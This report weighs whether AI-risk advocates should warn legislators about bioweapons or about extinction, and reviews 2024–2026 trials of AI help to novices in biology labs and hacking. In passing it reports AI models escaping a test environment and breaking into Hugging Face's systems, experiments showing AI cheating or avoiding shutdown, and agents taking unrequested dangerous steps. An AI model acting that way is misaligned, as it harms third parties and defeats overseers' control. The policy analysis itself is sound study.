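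Screening helps whether or not an attacker has used AI, so the case for it doesn't depend on the results of the uplift studies. OpenAI called for stronger screening in June 2025, while warning about its own future models.

Screening DNA orders would help only slightly against loss of control. An AI system that tried to develop a virus on its own, as Blumenthal imagined at the 2023 hearing, might need to order DNA and would then face the same check. But screening would not help anyone correct or switch off that system, and it would not affect one that did its damage through computers.

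## Telling legislators directly about extinction

Some advocates wanted to begin with extinction rather than weapons. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want advocates to tell legislators so. ControlAI, a campaign group, has been telling British legislators this since late 2024. Its experience is a rough test of whether weapons scenarios persuade better. If they do, legislators should have been noticeably less receptive to people who talked about extinction.

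### The argument against changing the subject

Some people advise advocates who fear superintelligence to talk instead about job losses, data centres' water use or terrorists with chatbots. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares gives four reasons to reject this advice. First, it is dishonest, and people notice, because arguments about a problem the speaker thinks is secondary don't quite make sense. Second, it is probably unnecessary, because in his experience officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to indirect arguments about deepfakes. Third, the remedies differ, since a law against AI-assisted bioterrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence, though he accepts that the problems overlap somewhat. Fourth, there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers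 to superintelligence.

The point about honesty applies only to people who hide their main fear. The points about remedies and time could hold even if talking about weapons is more persuasive, because an advocate could persuade a legislator to support a law that solves the wrong problem. Only the claim that advocates don't need the weapons argument is a prediction about how legislators will react.

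Soares's best-known evidence for telling legislators directly about extinction is a dinner in late 2024. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares writes that he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were "much bigger than that". He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped humanity out, and thought this could start within three years.

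The story suggests that some advocates choose a weapons example because they expect it to be better received, and that at least once they misjudged their listener. But it is about one unnamed official who had agreed to dine with people worried about AI, and Soares had a book to promote when he told it. He adds that people sometimes tell him such officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear.

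In the comments under his post, Soares made the broader accusation that advocates quite often talk to officials about AI-enabled biological risk without mentioning superintelligence or loss of control. Answering the objection that many people in Washington really do care about biological risk, he bet that these advocates were choosing issues they thought would "fly". He has sat in some of these meetings, so his account of what people said deserves weight, but he was guessing at their motives.

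Soares also thought this kind of advocacy "spends down future credibility", because an official who has heard only about bioweapons may be exasperated when the same person returns a year later to say that everyone will die. Soares, who shares the advocates' fears, came close to predicting the credibility reading. But he didn't connect his concern with the weak uplift results or name any official who had lost trust because of them.

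### A veto that supported both sides

Some of Soares's friends helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of these friends told him the advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

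Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that regulation would put America behind China, and to J. D. Vance, who had said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both men talked as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares thought this was a natural response to requests for annual reports, because people who believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for so little.

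But he granted that the bill's failure "didn't actually discriminate between our views". A bill might well fail because it alarmed people too much or because it was too timid for anyone to see its point. Newsom's stated reason supports neither view, since he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover.

The friend's view shifted a little when endorsements for the book arrived. Soares recalls approaching about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. The friend said such responses were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would take seriously, but added that bluntness working in 2025 didn't show it would have worked in 2023. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law. According to Soares, several members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in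 public.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weaker one surely would not have. He thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staffers had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates and experiments showing AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had also changed minds. But Soares, the leading critic of indirect advocacy, conceded that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a version of the 2024 bill that was explicit about extinction to be less likely to pass, though better for the public debate.

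### ControlAI in Westminster

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians as a policy adviser for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Unsolicited emails worked better than expected, provided someone kept following up. Most of the politicians knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot, and one staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

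One in three of the lawmakers the group met signed a statement that mentioned extinction, though people had told the group that none would. García Martínez takes the signatures more seriously than compliments, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Wasil had the same difficulty judging his reception in Washington in 2023.

The briefings are less blunt than the campaign's reputation suggests. García Martínez advises against simply announcing that AI might cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, the adviser hands over the 2023 extinction statement and lets the politician read the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who signed it. The adviser then explains why scientists don't fully understand the systems they train, and why we demand proof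 of safety from people who build bridges or sell medicines. ControlAI states its conclusion frankly, but it tailors the argument to its audience as carefully as any advocate who starts with bioweapons.

A politician could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* while thinking extinction very unlikely. The statement reports that scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It also asserts that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

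By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and claimed 112 supporters. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence in January. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), co-written by a forum user called lgonza, puts the total at 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them in Westminster. About 48 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

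The same analysis compares the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained about 94 a year with roughly three people working on it. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask did better than either on the more important measure of winning legislation, collecting 412 MPs' signatures and getting a climate law within three and a half years. The rates are hard to compare because the campaigns asked politicians for such different commitments. The writers also disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

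### What the signatures are worth

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, used its results in early 2026 to accuse other AI safety groups of avoiding the subject of extinction. He argues that most of them worry about seeming respectable because they act as if persuasion were the difficulty. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because legislators care about the risk once they hear that it could kill them, and that the hard part is getting their attention and informing them. But when someone proposes doing that, he says, the field comes up with a more comfortable project, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or raising awareness without mentioning extinction. He calls this pattern "the Spectre" and argues that, although each project is defensible, together they have left politicians uninformed for a decade.

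One critic replied that the evidence was underwhelming. Only 35 of the 112 supporters were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and 33 MPs had signed another motion about AI that February. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. That MP, Ben Lake, had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Alfour had counted such work among the comfortable alternatives, although García Martínez also shows Apollo's results to lawmakers. Another reader argued that attention may be enough to get legislators to sign a vague statement, but that a law costing companies a lot of money needs real persuasion.

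Alfour answered that he was trying to show that experts were wrong to call extinction unmentionable, not to measure ControlAI's overall effect. He is right on that point, since even a few dozen signatures refute a prediction of none. His charge against other groups needs much more evidence, because it assumes that briefings achieve more than the work he criticises, and a count of signatures can't establish that. The count also can't show that warnings about extinction persuade better than warnings about weapons, because nobody asked the same parliamentarians to sign a statement about bioweapons, and perhaps two in three would have done so.

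Some supporters have since publicly asked for a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger commitment than signing the original statement. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban it. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, and that the government said it was not the right approach. Bills that individual members introduce without the government's support rarely become law.

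However, it came after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sobel's bill might have attracted much less support a year earlier, however much groundwork ControlAI had done.

### Members of Congress

By one count in mid-2026, 40 sitting members of the US Congress, or about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI (AI that matches human abilities across the board) or loss of control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to score members' statements and, in a narrower count, found about 20 who took AGI seriously.

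Two of the 20 who took AGI seriously, Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned about losing an AI race to China rather than about AGI itself. Wasil had worried that legislators would respond this way.

Others in both parties have spoken about loss of control itself. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing where the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked whether any country's loss of control could give rise to an independent superintelligence. The Republican Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But members have many other worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that members at a 2026 briefing asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images, military use and energy consumption.

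On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. A week later, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the negotiations said that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher there, had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in extinction. If this account is right, a warning about extinction moved senators without a bioweapon scenario to support it. But Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company to deliver his warning, which makes a warning far more credible, and few advocates can do the same.

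### What message tests have found

An experiment could separate the effect of a message from the effects of the messenger and the timing. A search found no experiment that tested warnings about weapons and warnings about extinction on legislators or their staff. The message tests all used members of the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023 about their opinions, but not about which arguments persuaded them.

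The least encouraging study for Soares is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend building support around everyday concerns. The results also give little support to leading with weapons, because the winning themes were jobs and children. The study measured what might move citizens to act, which may differ from what holds a senator's attention in a private meeting.

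Campaigners' experiences differ. A former organiser at PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, told Soares's readers that the group had tried to recruit people through more immediate concerns and largely failed. It once got its material to a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to AI, and nobody responded.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that people need a real example to take warnings of AI catastrophe seriously. In July and August 2026, the research firm played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use ControlAI's list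 of eminent signatories to persuade Republican offices. The second script described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

Engagious calls the effect sizable but doesn't give a figure or say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. The story involves both a cyberattack and an AI system outside its makers' control, so the result doesn't show which one frightened people.

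Two other studies measured how people respond to hearing about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after an event at Harvard about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and none raised it. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the study had no comparison group.

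*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* had a better design, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles that differed in emotional tone. The fearful article increased people's sense of danger most, but the hopeful one increased their support for regulation most. All three articles were about existential risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether an article about bioweapons would have worked better.

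Ordinary polls can't settle the matter because their results depend so much on the question. In a survey that Rethink Priorities discusses in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents to the questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) instead used a slider that started at zero to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction in the next decade or two. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 per cent could agree with the statement and barely move the slider. Advocates and sceptics could therefore each quote a poll that seems to support their view of how worried the public is.

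### The case for starting with weapons

Without a direct comparison, the best argument for starting with weapons is that a legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still agree that terrorists shouldn't get expert help. This argument holds even if weapons aren't the more frightening topic. Engagious found similar agreement in its first round, where people supported all six policies it tested, including government safety tests and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

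Governments also have existing institutions for dealing with weapons threats, and diplomats seem to find these threats easier to agree on. A recent G7 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

The first laws may be useful beyond the danger that inspired them. Tests before release, incident reports and better protection for model weights would help a government that later worried about uncontrolled AI. Shlegeris, who wants far more regulation than SB 1047 offered, still thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. SB 53 suggests that a legislature can then go on to address loss of control of AI.

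None of this is a reason to leave extinction out. Soares suggests that an advocate politely tell a senator what the main danger is, then work with the senator wherever their interests overlap. An advocate could therefore open with bioweapons and raise extinction in the same meeting. ControlAI's statement similarly mentions extinction and national security within a few lines of each other.

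## The 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices

The RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024 involved no laboratory work, which Yann LeCun had already described as the hard part. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices with that work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices with only the internet, though they did a little better at most of the individual tasks.

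### Eight weeks at the bench

The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, all participants could come to the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week.

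The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' usual safety filters, and received new models as they came out. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the control group's computers. Only four people in that group later reported that they had occasionally used AI.

Participants got a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from checked whether it met a set standard.

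Three of the tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) resemble the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main measure. They thus avoided the kind of argument Gary Marcus had started about which comparison should have counted in OpenAI's experiment.

The researchers published percentages for each task, some of them in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial. They correspond to these numbers of people:

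| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet (of 77) | Succeeded with internet alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** |

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the control group. If AI made no difference, the AI group would get at least four of the nine completions by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

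### What nine completions can show

Nine completions are too few to measure AI's effect precisely. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. Active Site wrote that "one or two lucky participants" could swing the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a completion rate about a quarter of the control group's to one 2.6 times as high. For the 77 people with AI, that range corresponds to anywhere from one person finishing to about 13.

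Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 14 people to complete the core tasks without AI and 31 with it, a gap that a trial of this size would very probably have detected. Many fewer people finished. At the actual success rates, the researchers calculated, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten completions with AI instead of five. The difference would have been statistically significant only if about 13 people in the AI group had finished.

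A sceptic can fairly say that the AI of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent at this work in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had it failed. The results also make an effect as large as the trial's designers expected very unlikely, but they don't show that AI made no difference.

The individual tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 11 more people succeeded with AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That gap just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result may well be due to chance.

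The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group did better on 21 of the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These are probabilities of any benefit, however small. The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

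The researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial to work around the low completion rates, so the estimate is a good reason to run a larger trial but is weaker evidence than a larger trial would provide.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not email an expert or post a question on a forum, were not allowed to study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks.

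### Why models pass tests that their users fail

The result surprised many experts because AI models were already beating virologists on written tests. The best known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation. A question may offer ten answers, several of them right, and anyone who doesn't identify all the right ones gets no mark, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Virologists scored 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, scored about 45 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

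People who doubt that chatbots could help a terrorist often cite tacit knowledge as a barrier. Moulange thought the test had refuted the claim that this barrier could never be overcome, because virologists say that such problems delay their work. He accepted that the test could not measure physical skills such as pipetting.

Yet novices struggle to get the best out of AI even in tasks that involve no lab work. In a computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, Hindustan Times reported, which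 is higher than the experts but well below o3 alone.

The 4.16 figure sounds more alarming than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. That is a slightly smaller ratio, and it means the novices with AI still got roughly five answers in six wrong. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Still, even the lower end of the range is an increase of more than two and a half times, which is strong evidence that AI helps beginners solve biology problems at a computer.

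High test scores and a null laboratory result can both be right because a test supplies much of what a novice lacks. The expert who writes the question has already noticed what matters and described it in the proper terms. A beginner at the bench has to see that something is wrong, decide what to tell the AI, judge whether the answer makes sense and then carry it out by hand. The trial's main measure also required success at all three core tasks, so help with one did not count for anyone who failed another. Eleven more people grew cells with AI than without it, but most people in both groups failed to assemble the DNA.

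The records of how participants used AI fit this explanation. Two in five of them never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used AI more were not noticeably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

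Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to find out how much these errors mattered in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

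The trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. Better advice would probably help less than this comparison suggests, because the people who avoided the early mistakes may have been more capable already.

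Rodriguez and colleagues reported that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly written questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, but beginners can still make mistakes when following correct advice. SecureBio and RAND have also warned about AI and biological weapons for years, so a sceptic will want the trial itself repeated.

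### The rest of the evidence in 2026

A search found no later laboratory trial with newer models, so the best controlled evidence on what beginners can do in a laboratory is about models from the summer of 2025. Companies have replaced those models several times since.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Other, weaker studies show the same pattern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a tiny pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a basic procedure with AI or with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues noted that the public laboratory studies before their own trial had at most ten participants or were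 short.

In 2024, Anthropic gave some participants Claude for basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that they did better than people with internet access, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its normal safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes. Because both the model and the task changed between tests, we can't tell whether AI had improved or whether planning is easier to help with.

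A novice's lack of laboratory practice may eventually matter much less, if robots become able to do the whole job. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can carry out biological work that takes several steps and specialised software, which good answers to questions don't show. Leading models matched or exceeded experts, and one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. But in February 2026 Transformer reported that much of this work was still too complex to automate fully.

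### What the forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent would with it, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That would have been about nine people without AI and 21 with it. The actual numbers were five without AI and four with it.

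The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their medians were 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, compared with 8 and 16 per cent for the superforecasters. Perhaps people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is at first, though 17 virologists are too few to be sure.

The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

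Most of the forecasters had badly overestimated what AI would do for novices, yet more than half did not lower their estimate of the danger. That is defensible, because an outbreak could also begin with a laboratory accident, a government programme or a trained scientist, none of which the trial tested. The forecasters did think the trial was relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent. The fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent may not be entirely due to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

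The forecasters read the evidence narrowly, modestly adjusting their view of biological risk in its direction. They also expected few people to succeed in the next trial, predicting success rates among those with AI of 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Their earlier forecasts were too high, but these could prove too low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models.

### How people read the trial

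METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published five lessons written by a member of the trial's team. The writer reported that several people had revised their risk estimates "somewhat downwards" because of the result, and thought that AI's biological risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. METR still argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because good safeguards take months to develop. Trials are also slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running.

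The METR post mostly interprets the trial narrowly, stressing that it covered only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work, and that trials "cannot be the sole basis for risk assessment". But the writer says in a footnote that the trial offers useful insights about many other dangers, since models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. That is a reasonable point about how far to trust test scores, but the writer doesn't apply it to loss of control.

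Other early readers were equally cautious. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter on technology and biology, wrote that the trial did not prove AI either safe or dangerous, and valued it for measuring something that people had mostly argued about. A week after publication, Transformer presented the trial as one uncertain result among mixed evidence.

Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. If they are right, the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with training can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so AI is likely to help scientists before it helps beginners, and a government that waits for beginners to succeed will act too late. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber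 experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 most highly trained biologists would probably include none.

Novices and experts both deserve study, and METR wants trials with experts, though it expects them to be much harder to run. But advocates can't defend Amodei's original warning by pointing to experts. He warned about AI widening the range of possible attackers, and the trial is evidence that this had not happened by the summer of 2025, whether or not AI was helping people with doctorates.

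SecureBio's staff have instead disputed how long would-be attackers' inexperience will protect the public. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that critics lump together skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn routine techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of practice. The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had not expected, but only five of the group's 76 members completed all three core tasks.

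Institutions already worried about biological weapons stayed worried. RAND (2026) published a plan for nine overlapping safeguards in August, and Steph Guerra, who led the work, said that AI was lowering the barriers that had kept biological attacks out of reach for most people. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that autumn with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Officials had clearly not taken the trial as a reason to relax, though neither decision shows that they had weighed it and rejected it.

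In September Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to the Greek site Enikos, which summarised a New York Times analysis. His judgment concerned only misuse, and he worried more about future models built specially for biology.

An anonymous biologist came closer to treating the issue as one of credibility in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post written after the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The biologist accused the company of "fear-mongering" and of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. The post expressed fear that this would bring heavy regulation and stop models from answering even undergraduates' questions. The complaint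 is about Anthropic's credibility, but it doesn't depend on Active Site's result, so it is poor evidence that the trial reduced trust in advocates.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of American policy on weapons of mass destruction, rejects the whole scenario. He accepts that an unrestricted model could help with some of the laboratory work, but thinks that warnings usually leave out how hard it is to obtain a suitable organism and spread it. He asks why an angry loner would attempt this when he could buy a rifle. He would rather spend the money on natural pandemics and general laboratory security.

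Near the end, Mauroni jokes that everyone knows the real threat is SkyNet, which will seize America's nuclear weapons and wipe out humanity, "So why worry about a future bioterrorist threat?" He is mocking both fears, but he doesn't argue that if one is unfounded the other must be too, though a reader could easily come away thinking so. He bases his case on the history of bioterrorism and on what attackers are likely to want, and he doesn't mention the trial. The joke therefore isn't a full reading of the trial that links the two fears, though it comes the closest of anything written around the trial.

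In October 2026 Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also dismissed as fantasy the idea of a machine that develops a will of its own and decides to wage biological war. It equally rejected the idea that chatbots are harmless. It warned that AI agents with broad goals and weak supervision might take dangerous steps nobody had asked for, which is a misalignment concern. The article connected misalignment with biological risk in order to treat both as more serious, and did not rely on the trial for either.

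A search found no official or commentator who used Active Site's result to argue against the risk of loss of control. The search did not cover officials' statements systematically, so it may have missed someone who did.

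## Cyberattack warnings and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Advocates usually mentioned cyberattacks alongside bioweapons, but the evidence about cyberattacks has changed much faster. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so an AI system can do the work itself, whereas in biology it mostly has to advise someone in a laboratory. Researchers can legally rehearse attacks on practice networks, and criminals and spies leave traces. In 2025 the evidence that AI made hacking much easier was thin and disputed, but by the summer of 2026 it was strong. If weak evidence about misuse leads people to dismiss loss of control, strong evidence might lead them to take it more seriously, and the reactions of 2026 provide a rough test of this.

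### RAND's hacking trial

The British government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants could use AI, and the control groups could not. The researchers also sorted participants by skill to compare novices with people who had technical backgrounds. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hardest tasks were three "attack chains", each a series of steps that made up a complete operation against a practice system.

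AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. Most estimates were statistically insignificant at every skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. The trial divided 157 people by skill and access to AI, which leaves about 40 in each group if the groups were similar in size. With groups that small, a gap usually has to reach about 20 points to be significant, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit.

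AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues called "onboarding" uplift. They thought AI had given beginners some basic skills, some motivation to keep going, or both, but had not improved their performance throughout the chain. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The AI refused requests from half the people using it, and 40 per cent of those people had to follow up at least three times, so a model without safeguards might have helped more.

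RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, four members of the team published a follow-up with a very different message, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models that were publicly available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people in the original trial had struggled with the harder ones for eight hours. The person supervising it contributed no real hacking knowledge and mainly dealt with stalled processes.

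The follow-up had no novices and no control group, so it was not a second uplift trial. It also changed both the model and how it was used, replacing a chatbot that gives advice with an agent that does the work. One model built on an earlier model's progress, so not every success was independent. Nobody was defending the practice systems, while real targets have defenders who can also use AI. But almost no human had solved the harder challenges with a 2025 chatbot, which strongly suggests a large increase in what an unskilled person could attempt.

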